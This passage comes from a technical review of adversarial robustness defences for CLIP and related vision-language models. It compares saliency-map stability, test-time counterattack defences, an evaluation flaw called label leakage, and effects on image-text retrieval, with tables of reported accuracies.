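A_i = Σ_c w_c · λ_i · v_ic

A patch with λ = 0.8 and Σ w_c v_ic = −0.3 gets a value of −0.24, while Grad-ECLIP would give it 0. Feng and colleagues keep negative values because they also want the evidence against a match to stay the same under attack.

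They build a similar map over the words of the prompt. Changing only the image can move this map too, because the match score's gradients depend on both inputs. The complete loss is

L = L_nat + 5 · L_adv + 0.05 · L_VAA + 0.03 · L_TAA

L_nat and L_adv are classification losses on the clean and the attacked image. L_VAA is the L2 distance between the two image maps, and L_TAA is the KL divergence between the two text maps. Both maps in each pair come from the tuned model, so they could drift together from the original CLIP's maps without increasing L_VAA or L_TAA.

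The image map contains a gradient, so training with it requires second derivatives, as the gradient penalty on classifiers did. Feng and colleagues don't report training times, so it is unclear how much time prompt tuning still saves.

The main test used a ViT-B/32 trained on 16 ImageNet images per class with a two-step attack at 1/255, then tested with a 100-step attack at the same budget. FAP is an earlier defence that also tunes prompts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

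| Test set | CLIP | FAP | CBA-FAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.1 / 1.6 | 52.5 / 22.9 | 53.9 / 23.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 91.5 / 26.2 | 87.8 / 65.4 | 86.8 / 63.7 |
| DTD (textures) | 43.7 / 5.1 | 30.9 / 16.9 | 30.3 / 18.3 |
| EuroSAT | 45.2 / 0.0 | 15.3 / 10.0 | 21.5 / 11.5 |
| Pets | 87.4 / 3.3 | 78.2 / 43.8 | 81.2 / 45.6 |
| Aircraft | 19.2 / 0.0 | 10.7 / 2.8 | 13.4 / 3.0 |
| Food101 | 80.5 / 5.0 | 55.8 / 19.6 | 58.1 / 19.8 |
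| Flowers | 66.9 / 1.7 | 51.2 / 27.2 | 53.9 / 27.4 |
| Cars | 60.4 / 0.3 | 38.7 / 11.8 | 42.6 / 13.2 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 62.1 / 1.2 | 52.5 / 22.4 | 53.4 / 22.4 |
| UCF101 (actions) | 62.0 / 2.5 | 51.7 / 23.8 | 51.2 / 23.3 |
| Mean | 61.9 / 4.3 | 47.8 / 24.2 | 49.7 / 24.7 |

CBA-FAPT improves on FAP by 1.9 points in clean accuracy and 0.5 in robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is still 12.2 points below CLIP's, with an 8-point drop on ImageNet itself, so freezing the encoders did not prevent a large loss.

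On the ten datasets that both papers use, TGA-ZSR lost 12.9 points on average and CBA-FAPT 12.4, each compared with its own CLIP baseline. TGA-ZSR's published mean loss, 8 points over a different set of datasets, is much smaller than CBA-FAPT's, mostly because of TGA-ZSR's small losses on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and its gain on Tiny ImageNet.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues tested the terms of the loss by adding them one at a time. They split the classes of each of the 11 datasets into base classes, used in training, and new classes. The figures are means over the datasets.

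| Loss | Base classes, clean / robust | New classes, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 60.38 / 30.69 | 46.18 / 20.25 |
| + clean images | 69.11 / 35.72 | 51.74 / 23.38 |
| + image-map term | 69.32 / 36.45 | 53.42 / 24.17 |
| + text-map term | 70.74 / 38.22 | 55.74 / 25.44 |

Here map consistency seems to help clean accuracy without an anchor to the original model. Steadying the image map added 0.2 points on base classes and 1.7 on new ones, and steadying the text map added 1.4 and 2.3. Training on clean images as well as attacked ones had a larger effect than both map terms together. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so the smallest gains could be noise. It also gives no result for the original CLIP on this split.

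### Whether the maps became more stable

None of the three papers uses a measure such as top-k IoU to compare a model's clean and attacked maps directly. The closest evidence is in an appendix to the 2026 paper, which reports a localisation score for clean and attacked images from ImageNet-S-919, a set covering 919 classes. The score measures how well the maps overlap with hand-drawn object outlines.

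| Model | Text-guided map, clean / attacked | Comp-TGA map, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.2907 / 0.2834 | 0.3509 / 0.3516 |
| Tuned CLIP | 0.2914 / 0.2903 | 0.3568 / 0.3569 |

For the text-guided map, tuning reduced the drop under attack from 0.0073 to 0.0011. But the drop was tiny even before tuning, and Comp-TGA's map showed no drop even on the original CLIP. Either the attack barely moves these maps on average, or the score doesn't capture the movement. For example, a map that shifts from a dog's head to its tail could keep the same overlap with the dog's outline.

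Tuning also barely changed localisation on clean images, as expected, because the loss trains the model to reproduce the original CLIP's maps. Using Comp-TGA's map on the original model improved the score far more, from 0.291 to 0.351, without reducing accuracy. Gong and colleagues' results also suggest using a better explainer rather than retraining when the only aim is to find the object.

Yu and colleagues ran one attack that partly targets the map, maximising a classification error plus λ times the distance between the attacked map and the original clean map. Mean robust accuracy was 39.6% for TGA-ZSR and 42.4% for Comp-TGA, only two or three points lower than under the ordinary attack. They report only robust accuracy, not how far the maps moved, and they acknowledge that the attack may need refinement.

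No paper tests the trained model with an explanation method other than the one used in training. The TGA-ZSR experiments use Grad-CAM only as a substitute in the training loss, and Feng and colleagues illustrate stability with pictures of the kind of map they train on. This gap is serious because Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a defence can make gradient maps more stable but attention maps less stable. There is no evidence that Grad-ECLIP maps are more stable for a TGA-ZSR model than for CLIP.

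## Defences that leave the model's weights unchanged

Some defences change only the explainer, which avoids the accuracy loss from retraining and leaves every label and search ranking unchanged. Others alter the image or its embedding just before CLIP classifies it. These test-time defences also need no retraining, but they can change the label of an image that nobody has attacked.

### Averaging the map over noisy copies

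SmoothGrad makes a gradient map steadier by averaging it over noisy copies of the image:

M(x) = (1/n) Σ_i g(x + z_i)

Here g is the ordinary gradient map, n is the number of copies, and each z_i is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The copies affect only the map, and the label still comes from the original image. Neither clean nor robust accuracy can therefore change, so an attack that changes CLIP's label works as well as before.

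Without noise, for example, the slope of a single ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 when its input changes from −0.05 to 0.05. With many noisy copies, the average slope at input x is the probability that x plus the noise is positive.

| Noise σ | Average slope at −0.05 | Average slope at 0.05 | Change between the two | Distance from the true slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
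| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Adding more noise in SmoothGrad makes the saliency map steadier but moves it further from the gradient of the model that assigns the label. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score, so SmoothGrad explains a smoothed version of CLIP rather than the version used for classification.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, analyse this trade-off between stability and fidelity, where fidelity means closeness to the original gradient map. They conclude that the right amount of smoothing depends on how much of each an application needs. In their analysis, a map is stable if it changes little when the random choices made during training change, so their result doesn't show how much smoothing would protect CLIP's maps from a small change to the image. The example above does suggest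 that the two problems have a similar remedy.

Averaging over n noisy copies takes n forward and backward passes instead of one. At Zhao and colleagues' 0.017 seconds per map, averaging Grad-ECLIP over 50 copies run one after another would take about 0.85 seconds. Using fewer copies saves time but adds randomness. In the example with σ = 0.1, each copy has a slope of either 0 or 1, and the average typically misses its long-run value by about 0.07 with 50 copies and 0.15 with 10. Reusing the same noise for every image would stop the map from changing between runs, but would not remove this error.

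### Which CLIP explainers change least

Users can also switch to an explainer that is inherently more stable. In *Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP*, an undergraduate thesis from the Federal University of Pernambuco, Calixto (2025) compared nine explainers on a CLIP ViT-B/16, using 5,285 photographs of ten kinds of object. Calixto altered each photograph with a single step that raised its match score with the text, because such a change should leave the label unchanged.

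The table compares the maps before and after the change, at budgets of 4/255 and 32/255. M2IB is an explainer designed to keep only the image features relevant to the text.

| Explainer | Rank correlation | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.655 / 0.615 | 0.56 / 0.52 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.636 / 0.588 | between 0.54 and 0.61 |
| M2IB | 0.605 / 0.538 | between 0.54 and 0.61 |
| Rollout | lower than the three above | 0.731 / 0.705 |
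| Raw attention | lower than the three above | 0.877 / 0.868 |
| RISE | below 0.01 | about 0.386 |

The thesis concludes that Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery are steadier than RISE and raw attention. This is true when steadiness is measured by rank correlation, but raw attention has by far the highest structural similarity. Calixto points out that a map can score well on structural similarity because it barely responds to the image. CLIP's raw attention maps are also nearly blank outside a few patches, which raises their score. Near-blank areas may also have raised the score of Gong and colleagues' tuned model.

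Grad-ECLIP also did best on the overlap of the 100 most important pixels. This test is narrow because one ViT-B/16 patch covers 256 pixels, so the top 100 may all lie in one patch.

RISE's correlation is so close to zero that its random masks may be contributing as well as the altered image. A new set of masks could change the map even if the image stayed the same. Running RISE twice on an unaltered image, with new masks each time, would show how much of the instability comes from the masks.

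The ranking is useful but provisional, because the thesis is not peer-reviewed and its perturbation targets the match score, not the map. An attack designed to move Grad-ECLIP's map could do more damage. Even in the thesis's test, the smallest change lowered the map's rank correlation to 0.655. Still, switching to Grad-ECLIP does not affect accuracy, and Gong and colleagues found that it also localises objects well. CLIP Surgery also leaves accuracy unchanged, provided that its modified encoder produces only the map and the original encoder still produces the label.

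### Counterattacking a suspicious image

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced test-time counterattack (TTC), the first test-time defence designed for CLIP. TTC relies on their finding that adding a little random noise to an attacked image moved its embedding less than the same noise moved a clean image's. Only stronger noise moved the attacked image's embedding much. They call this resistance to weak noise "false stability" and describe the attacked image as trapped in a small region of wrong embeddings.

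TTC begins by adding random noise n of up to 4/255 to the image and measuring how far the embedding moves relative to its length:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

The default threshold is 0.2. If an embedding of length 10 moves by 2.5, τ is 0.25 and TTC treats the image as clean. If it moves by only 1.2, τ is 0.12 and TTC counterattacks. It searches for the perturbation δ that pushes the embedding as far as possible from where it started:

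max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with no value of δ above 4/255

By default, the search takes two steps. TTC then averages the starting noise and the perturbation after each step, giving the last perturbation about 87% of the weight.

This search does not steer the image towards the right class. It is meant to move an attacked image out of the wrong class's region and into a better one, but it can also move a clean image away from the right label. The threshold limits this harm. A higher threshold catches more attacked images but also counterattacks more clean ones, so it tends to raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. Xing and colleagues chose the threshold using only clean images. Even images that pass the test are changed, because TTC leaves the random noise in them.

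*Diversifying Counterattacks* argues that TTC searches too narrowly, because moving away from a wrong embedding does not necessarily undo an attack on the label. It proposes a successor, Directional Orthogonal Counterattack (DOC). At every step, DOC widens the search by adding a random direction at right angles to the gradient and carrying over part of the previous step.

DOC also replaces the yes-or-no threshold with a gradual one. It adds noise several times, averages the cosine similarity between the noisy embeddings and the original, and subtracts the average from 1 to get a score s. The weight of the counterattack is

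w = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(τ − s)))

where τ is now a fixed threshold and γ controls how sharp the transition is. With τ = 0.10 and γ = 50, for instance, a score of 0.06 gives a weight of 0.88 and a score of 0.14 gives 0.12. Random noise makes up the rest. The paper's text and formula disagree here. The text treats a low score as a sign of a clean image, but the formula gives low scores the stronger counterattack. The formula fits the false stability that Xing and colleagues observed, so the text is probably mistaken.

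### Clean accuracy and speed

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares TTC with several other defences. One of them, R-TPT, leaves the image encoder unchanged and adjusts the text prompt for each image. It makes several altered views of the image, tunes the prompt to make CLIP more confident about each view, and combines the predictions, giving more weight to views that seem reliable. TTE only combines predictions over transformed copies of the image.

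The paper's own method, BaP, changes one weight matrix, so it is not strictly a defence that leaves the weights unchanged. The change makes attacked images trigger a strong response in a chosen direction inside the encoder. BaP then alters only the images whose response exceeds a threshold, set so that about 5% of clean ImageNet images would exceed it.

Each accuracy cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255, both in percent. The last column is the average time per image on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

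| Defence | ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, ViT-L/14 | Mean of 16 datasets, ViT-B/16 | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 0.0 | 68.1 / 0.6 | 63.6 / 1.0 | 3.4 |
| TTC | 44.0 / 24.6 | 40.9 / 27.8 | 54.7 / 35.8 | 55.0 / 24.5 | 34.2 |
| R-TPT | 57.4 / 30.2 | 66.7 / 51.0 | 71.2 / 60.0 | 63.3 / 51.2 | 176.3 |
| TTE | 61.3 / 24.1 | 66.2 / 23.2 | 71.5 / 32.4 | 63.2 / 23.7 | 5.4 |
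| BaP | 53.4 / 43.6 | 60.3 / 39.6 | 65.9 / 60.7 | 61.1 / 52.3 | 30.6 |

In *Backdoor as Probe*, TTC lowered ImageNet accuracy by 13 to 23 points. R-TPT and TTE lost almost no accuracy on average, and on the two larger encoders they beat undefended CLIP on ImageNet. Part of that gain may be possible without a defence, because the paper uses one plain prompt template for every class and better prompts would probably raise its undefended baseline. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 74.9% on ImageNet for an undefended ViT-L/14, more than R-TPT or TTE reached in *Backdoor as Probe*.

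Averaging also hides R-TPT's large losses on some datasets. On the ViT-B/16, its clean accuracy fell from 42.9% to 29.6% on EuroSAT's satellite pictures and from 59.6% to 51.8% on CIFAR-100. TTC, by contrast, gained 2.7 points on EuroSAT and 3.5 on CIFAR-100, but lost 27.3 on Food101 and 18.6 on photographs of cars. One possible reason is that noise moves the embeddings of small, blurry pictures further than those of sharp photographs, so TTC's fixed threshold leads it to counterattack the sharp photographs and leave the blurry pictures alone.

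R-TPT takes about 52 times as long as plain CLIP, and TTC about 10 times. BaP's average is for an equal mix of clean images, which take 3.75 milliseconds, and attacked images, which take 57.37 milliseconds. If attacks were rare, the average would be close to 3.75 milliseconds. TTC takes about 33 milliseconds even on clean images.

In a small test on LLaVA, a language model scored the meaning of captions for 100 clean photographs. TTC lowered the score from 100 to 84.4, while BaP kept it at 99.9.

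### Why papers disagree about the same defence

Estimates of how much TTC reduces clean accuracy vary widely between research groups. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) tested TTC with a ViT-B/32 on 12 datasets and found that mean clean accuracy fell from 66.5% to 62.6%. *Backdoor as Probe* includes the same 12 datasets, so its published scores allow a closer comparison.

| Source and encoder, same 12 datasets | CLIP, clean | TTC, clean | Loss in points |
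|---|---|---|---|
| *ReACT-CLIP*, ViT-B/32 | 66.5 | 62.6 | 4.0 |
| *Backdoor as Probe*, ViT-B/32 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 2.3 |
| *Backdoor as Probe*, ViT-B/16 | 68.8 | 61.0 | 7.7 |

Changing the encoder affected the results more than changing the research group did. *Backdoor as Probe* kept each defence's original settings, but a threshold chosen for one encoder may work poorly for another, because noise moves different encoders' embeddings by different amounts. The choice of datasets also matters, since the 12 used do not include ImageNet, where TTC does much more harm.

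Robust accuracy varies even more. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, TTC kept a mean of 23.6% across nine datasets in Malik and colleagues' tests with a ViT-B/32, but at most 0.6% in any of four groups of datasets in *Backdoor as Probe*, which used a ViT-B/16. The two papers also used different versions of AutoAttack, and the published settings don't show whether this or the encoder explains the gap.

Most of these attacks are also computed against plain CLIP, without accounting for the defence that then tries to undo the perturbation. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have defeated earlier test-time defences by designing attacks for them. In *Backdoor as Probe*, an attack that also suppresses BaP's detector reduced ImageNet robust accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. That attack did not account for the correction step, so one that did might reduce accuracy further.

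### Counting mistakes as successful defences

Malik and colleagues found a flaw in how some papers calculate robust accuracy. It concerns images that CLIP misclassifies before any attack.

An attack can give a defence information about the correct label, a problem Malik and colleagues call label leakage. Suppose CLIP labels a clean photograph of a wolf "dog". A test that attacks every image will use the true label, "wolf", to push this image's embedding further from "wolf". A defence that reverses the push may overshoot the starting point and move the embedding into the region for "wolf". The test then counts a successful defence, although CLIP had misclassified the clean image.

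AOM averages the embeddings of several noisy copies of an image and moves the original embedding towards that average and slightly beyond it. Defend-CLIP does the same, but only for images that look suspicious. In tests with a stronger correction than either defence uses by default, robust accuracy appeared to reach 85.3% at an attack budget of 16/255, although undefended CLIP's clean accuracy on the same datasets was only 66.5%.

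As a control, Malik and colleagues applied Defend-CLIP's correction to the same misclassified images without attacking them first. Hardly any labels became correct, compared with tens of thousands when the images had been attacked, so the correction was reversing information the attack had added.

At Defend-CLIP's published settings, the error is smaller. It adds 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255. For example, suppose CLIP labels 665 of 1,000 clean images correctly. After an attack, a defence recovers 450 of those and also corrects 45 of the 335 that CLIP had mislabelled. The flawed method counts all 495 and gives 49.5%, but the defence protected only 45.0%.

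The corrected test attacks only images that CLIP labels correctly and sends the rest through the defence unaltered. The table gives the mean results over 12 datasets, in percent, for a ViT-B/32. SS-TPT tunes text prompts, as R-TPT does, and MAC is a counterattack guided by several views of the image. FARE, the fine-tuned encoder, is included for comparison.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
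|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 54.4 | 22.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| DOC | 62.9 | 43.7 | 32.4 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| SS-TPT | 63.3 | 55.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 13.1 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 |
| MAC | 66.1 | 23.7 | 33.3 | 19.0 | 8.8 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 10.6 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

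All the test-time defences except AOM lost less than 4 points of clean accuracy, compared with 12 for FARE. AOM lost 16 points because it corrects every image, attacked or not. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 27.7%, less than half of CLIP's.

Malik and colleagues demonstrated the flaw only for AOM and Defend-CLIP, so it is unclear how much it affected earlier results for TTC and DOC. The results in *Backdoor as Probe*, published a month later, hint at the same flaw. With a ViT-B/32, BaP correctly labelled 19.8% of attacked aircraft images, while undefended CLIP correctly labelled 17.3% of clean ones. The higher accuracy under attack suggests that the test also attacked images that CLIP had already misclassified.

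### Matching the correction to the image

ReACT-CLIP uses the same correction as AOM but decides for each image how strong it should be. It adds weak noise and stronger noise to the image and measures how far the embedding moves in each case, d_low and d_high. The relative increase,

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low,

tends to be larger for stronger attacks. A linear formula, 0.03 + 0.042r, turns it into the noise level for ten new copies of the image. The defence averages their embeddings to get f̄ and computes

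f_out = f(x) + 2(f̄ − f(x))

If weak noise moves an embedding by 0.20 and stronger noise by 0.30, r is 0.5 and the noise level is 0.051. If the distances are 0.10 and 0.40, r is 3 and the level rises to 0.156.

ReACT-CLIP applies the correction only if r + J is at least 0.7, where J measures how much the class probabilities change after a mild distortion of the image. Malik and colleagues varied this threshold, which shows what caution costs:

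| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 64.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.70 | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| 0.80 | 65.9 | 57.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.90 | 66.2 | 55.3 | 60.6 |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 increased clean accuracy by 1.6 points but reduced accuracy under the weakest attack by 4.3 points. Stronger attacks are easy to detect at any of these thresholds. At a threshold of 0.70, the test left alone 95.4% of the clean images that CLIP labels correctly. A version that used only r, with a threshold of 0.35, left alone 74.2% of them.

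The defence needs 14 forward passes through the image encoder instead of one, but no gradients. Defend-CLIP needs 13.

The robust accuracies may still be too high. Even in the corrected test, the attacker uses the true label and does not know about the defence, so the perturbation still carries information that the correction can reverse. This would help explain why ReACT-CLIP's accuracy is no lower at 16/255 (59.8%) than at 1/255 (58.5%), and why AOM is more accurate on images attacked at 1/255 (55.9%) than on clean ones (50.6%). An attacker who knew about the correction could try to avoid leaving this information in the perturbation. This doubt does not affect the clean accuracies, which involve no attack.

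### Which image the map explains

The published tests of TTC, DOC, ReACT-CLIP and BaP evaluate labels, or captions in BaP's case, and don't appear to check saliency maps. Anyone testing the maps would first have to decide what they should explain, because the label no longer comes from the image the user supplied.

With TTC, DOC and BaP, the label can come from an altered image, x + δ. A map computed on the original x explains plain CLIP's label, which may differ from the one the user receives. Computing the map on x + δ explains the label received, but the alteration can also change the map. In Calixto's test, a perturbation of 4/255, the same size as TTC's budget, lowered the rank correlation of Grad-ECLIP's maps to 0.655. That perturbation had a different direction, so the figure is only a rough guide. TTC also starts from fresh random noise each time, so two runs on the same photograph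 could produce different maps.

TTC's hard threshold is another source of instability. If two nearly identical photographs scored 0.199 and 0.201, TTC would counterattack one and add only random noise to the other, and their saliency maps could differ for that reason alone. DOC's gradual weighting should reduce such differences.

ReACT-CLIP corrects the embedding, so there is no single altered image to explain. One can still take the gradient of the corrected score. If the noise level is fixed and the final rescaling of the embedding is left out, the formula for f_out gives

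corrected map = 2 × SmoothGrad map − original gradient map

The defence therefore includes SmoothGrad but also subtracts the unsmoothed gradient, which can produce strange maps. For the single ReLU unit with σ = 0.5, the original slopes at −0.05 and 0.05 are 0 and 1, and SmoothGrad gives 0.46 and 0.54. The corrected slopes are 0.92 and 0.08, almost the reverse of the original. If the factor in ReACT-CLIP's formula were 1 instead of 2, the corrected map would be exactly the SmoothGrad map, and the label would come from the same smoothed model that the map explains.

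R-TPT poses a different problem because it tunes a new prompt for each picture, which changes the text that the map explains. A map for the user's own words would explain a match that did not decide the label. Using the tuned prompt instead would explain a match with numbers that no longer correspond to a readable phrase. R-TPT also combines several views of the picture to choose the final label, and each view has its own map.

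## What happens to image-text retrieval

Classification accuracy is a poor guide to how much a defence that alters CLIP's embeddings will reorder its search results.

The main studies of map defences don't report both map stability and clean Recall@K before and after training for the same CLIP model, which would be the most direct evidence. The available results include clean recall for an attention-based defence on models other than CLIP, and recall under attack for TGA-ZSR. Most of the remaining evidence concerns FARE encoders and doesn't include any test of their maps.

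### Why a ranking can change when labels don't

Suppose a user searches with a text t, and two images have embeddings v₁ and v₂, all of length 1. The order of the images depends on the gap t · v₁ − t · v₂. If a defence moves the first embedding by d₁ and the second by d₂, and neither movement is longer than λ, the gap changes by

|t · d₁ − t · d₂| ≤ ‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ ≤ 2λ

Choosing between two captions for one image is safer than choosing between two images for one caption, because only one image embedding moves. As with class labels, the gap between the two captions' scores can change by at most λ‖t_a − t_b‖, which is small when the captions are similar. With λ = 0.05 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 between the captions, that limit is 0.05 × √0.2, or about 0.022. The gap between two images' scores can change by up to 0.10, more than four times as much.

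These limits are worst cases. The gap changes by the full 0.10 only if one image moves towards the text and the other moves away from it. If both move by the same amount in the same direction, the gap doesn't change. For independent movements in random directions, with embeddings of 512 numbers, the gap would typically change by about 0.003 for the two images and 0.001 for the two captions. Image ranking is still more fragile than caption ranking, but the absolute difference is much smaller than the limits suggest.

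A defence's effect on retrieval also depends on the number of candidate images. The usual test sets contain 1,000 images for Flickr30k and 5,000 for MS-COCO, many of them showing similar scenes. If each wrong image independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of outranking the right one after a defence moves the embeddings, the right image would lose first place in about 0.1% of searches among 10 images and 39% of searches among 5,000. A ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels for each image, so accuracy on it is weak evidence of accuracy in a search among thousands.

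### A defence that changes cross-attention

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, defend retrieval by changing attention inside the model. They noticed that removing function words, such as "the" and "of", from the captions made attacks on images succeed less often. Removing verbs or adjectives did not make attacks less successful, and it lowered clean recall more than removing function words did.

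Their method, Function-word De-Attention (FDA), keeps these words in the caption but reduces their influence. It applies to models with a fusion encoder, in which caption words attend to image regions. FDA computes this cross-attention for the whole caption and again for the function words alone. It normalises the function-word scores in two ways, across image regions and across words. It then subtracts each version from the original attention and keeps the smaller result at every position. If the original value is 0.50 and the two function-word values are 0.10 and 0.20, full subtraction leaves 0.40 and 0.30, so FDA keeps 0.30.

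CLIP has no fusion encoder, so Tian and colleagues tested ALBEF, TCL and BLIP instead. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary images with FDA in place. For comparison, they adapted TeCoA and FARE to the same models, using a low perturbation budget of 1/255 to limit the loss of clean recall. The table gives clean Recall@1 in percent for both search directions.

| Model and test set | No defence | TeCoA | FARE | FDA |
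|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, Flickr30k | 95.90 / 85.60 | 91.20 / 81.44 | 91.10 / 81.48 | 95.60 / 85.50 |
| TCL, Flickr30k | 94.90 / 84.02 | 92.10 / 80.40 | 91.70 / 78.22 | 94.40 / 83.82 |
| BLIP, Flickr30k | 97.20 / 87.30 | 90.30 / 78.04 | 89.70 / 77.72 | 96.50 / 86.84 |
| ALBEF, MS-COCO | 77.60 / 60.70 | 68.04 / 53.07 | 69.28 / 53.58 | 77.70 / 60.63 |

The paper labels the first figure in each pair text-to-image and the second image-to-text, but these labels are probably swapped. Each Flickr30k image has five correct captions, so finding one of them is normally easier than finding the single correct image for a caption.

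FDA lost at most 0.7 points in either retrieval direction, while FARE lost between 3.2 and 9.6. FARE's usual advantage over TeCoA also disappeared. The two differed by at most slightly more than two points, and neither was consistently better.

FDA's effect on attacks varied between models. In each attack, the attacker tried to make the model match an image with a chosen wrong caption. On Flickr30k at 4/255, FDA cut the success rate of a strong standard attack against BLIP from about 86% in both directions to 28% in one and 16% in the other. Another attack masked the function words in the caption to evade FDA. Against TCL at 4/255, this attack succeeded more often with FDA than without it (86% versus 82% in one direction and 78% versus 73% in the other).

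These rates measure changes in the match, not in a saliency map. In Tian and colleagues' example of the effect on attention, an attack moves the highlighted area to the wrong person, and removing function words moves it back. They also fine-tuned ALBEF for visual grounding, the task of finding the part of an image that a phrase describes. On one of the two test splits, FDA raised clean accuracy from 65.9% to 66.8% and cut the success rate of the strong attack at 2/255 from 11.2% to 2.4%. This is closer to a test of localisation under attack, but it doesn't compare a map before and after a perturbation.

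FDA therefore shows that a model can keep its recall when a defence changes its attention. This result may not carry over to CLIP, because CLIP ranks images by a single cosine similarity and has no cross-attention to correct.

### Attacked recall for TGA-ZSR

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests TGA-ZSR on retrieval. TGA-ZSR penalises differences between CLIP's patch-text maps for clean and attacked images. The paper's own method, SAFT, uses the same loss but a different attack during training, so it includes the same map penalties.

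Most earlier methods attack an image by lowering its match with one short prompt, such as "This is a photo of a dog". Zhang and colleagues found that such an attack often fails against fuller descriptions. For six kinds of animal, the attack lowered every image's match with the short prompt, but it lowered the match with a set of descriptions written by a language model for only 64.8% of images. This matters for retrieval because people's captions are more like the descriptions than the prompt.

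SAFT collects several descriptions of each class from a language model and keeps the five closest to the class name in CLIP's text embedding space. It then searches for the perturbation that lowers the image's average match with all five, and trains the image encoder to restore that match. SAFT-L, the version in the retrieval test, takes about 1.4 times as long per training pass as TGA-ZSR and uses 1.8 times as much memory.

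For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues tuned a ViT-B/32 on Tiny ImageNet with an attack budget of 1/255. They then put the tuned image encoders into a search system and attacked the images with AutoAttack at the same budget. The table gives recall in percent.

| Test set | TGA-ZSR, finding images / captions | SAFT-L, finding images / captions |
|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 34.27 / 41.64 | 35.36 / 43.32 |
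| Flickr8k | 57.40 / 66.80 | 58.86 / 68.60 |
| Flickr30k | 61.14 / 69.40 | 63.86 / 72.10 |

SAFT-L led by 1.1 to 2.7 points in retrieval under attack. Under the same attack, it led in classification by a similar margin, an average of 1.2 points over 15 datasets. Fuller descriptions therefore seem to help a little in both tasks.

The comparison includes neither clean recall nor an undefended CLIP, so readers can't tell how much retrieval accuracy either defence loses. The paper also doesn't state the K in its Recall@K figures. It is probably larger than 1, because TGA-ZSR's 34.27% for finding attacked MS-COCO images is higher than the clean Recall@1 of 31.2% that another group measured for a ViT-B/16, which has finer patches than the encoder here. Comparing the table with Recall@1 figures from elsewhere could therefore make an attacked model look better than an undefended one.

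The classification loss is easier to estimate. SAFT-L's mean clean accuracy on the 15 datasets outside the training data was 55.3%, about 10 points below what Yu and colleagues measured for the original ViT-B/32. Zhang and colleagues' own results include a row labelled "CLIP", at 52.7%, but that model was fine-tuned on ordinary Tiny ImageNet images, so it can't serve as the baseline.

### FARE encoders in an image search

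FARE is the most useful stand-in for Gong and colleagues' map-cleaning method because it trains CLIP in nearly the same way. In *Poison once, fool many*, Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues measured the clean recall of two FARE encoders while testing defences against poisoned image databases.

Their attack adds one altered photograph to the database so that it appears at the top of a search. The attacker doesn't know the user's exact words, so the method generates up to 15 variations of a likely query and changes the photograph's pixels to raise its total similarity to all of them. On Flickr30k, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and an undefended ViT-B/16, a poisoned image ranked first for 94.0% of new queries.

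FARE made the attack much harder. The encoder tuned at 4/255 kept the attack's success rate below 20% on both datasets, even when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16/255. Attacks on FARE encoders concentrated their changes on people and other foreground subjects, while attacks on ordinary CLIP spread them over the whole picture. The attack follows the gradient of the match score, so this pattern fits Gong and colleagues' finding that similar training moves simple gradient maps onto the object.

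The other defence in the study compresses every image in the database as a JPEG before CLIP processes it. Compression requires no retraining and removes some of the fine detail that an attack relies on. The table gives the clean recall, in percent, for finding an image from a caption.

| Model | Flickr30k, Recall@1 / Recall@5 | MS-COCO, Recall@1 / Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.2 / 85.2 | 31.2 / 53.9 |
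| The same, JPEG quality 99 | 59.4 / 84.7 | 31.2 / 53.7 |
| The same, JPEG quality 94 | 61.7 / 86.3 | 31.1 / 53.6 |
| The same, JPEG quality 89 | 58.0 / 84.9 | 29.5 / 51.7 |
| FARE ViT-L/14, 2/255 | 67.5 / 88.7 | 36.2 / 59.4 |
| FARE ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 62.4 / 86.4 | 31.8 / 55.0 |

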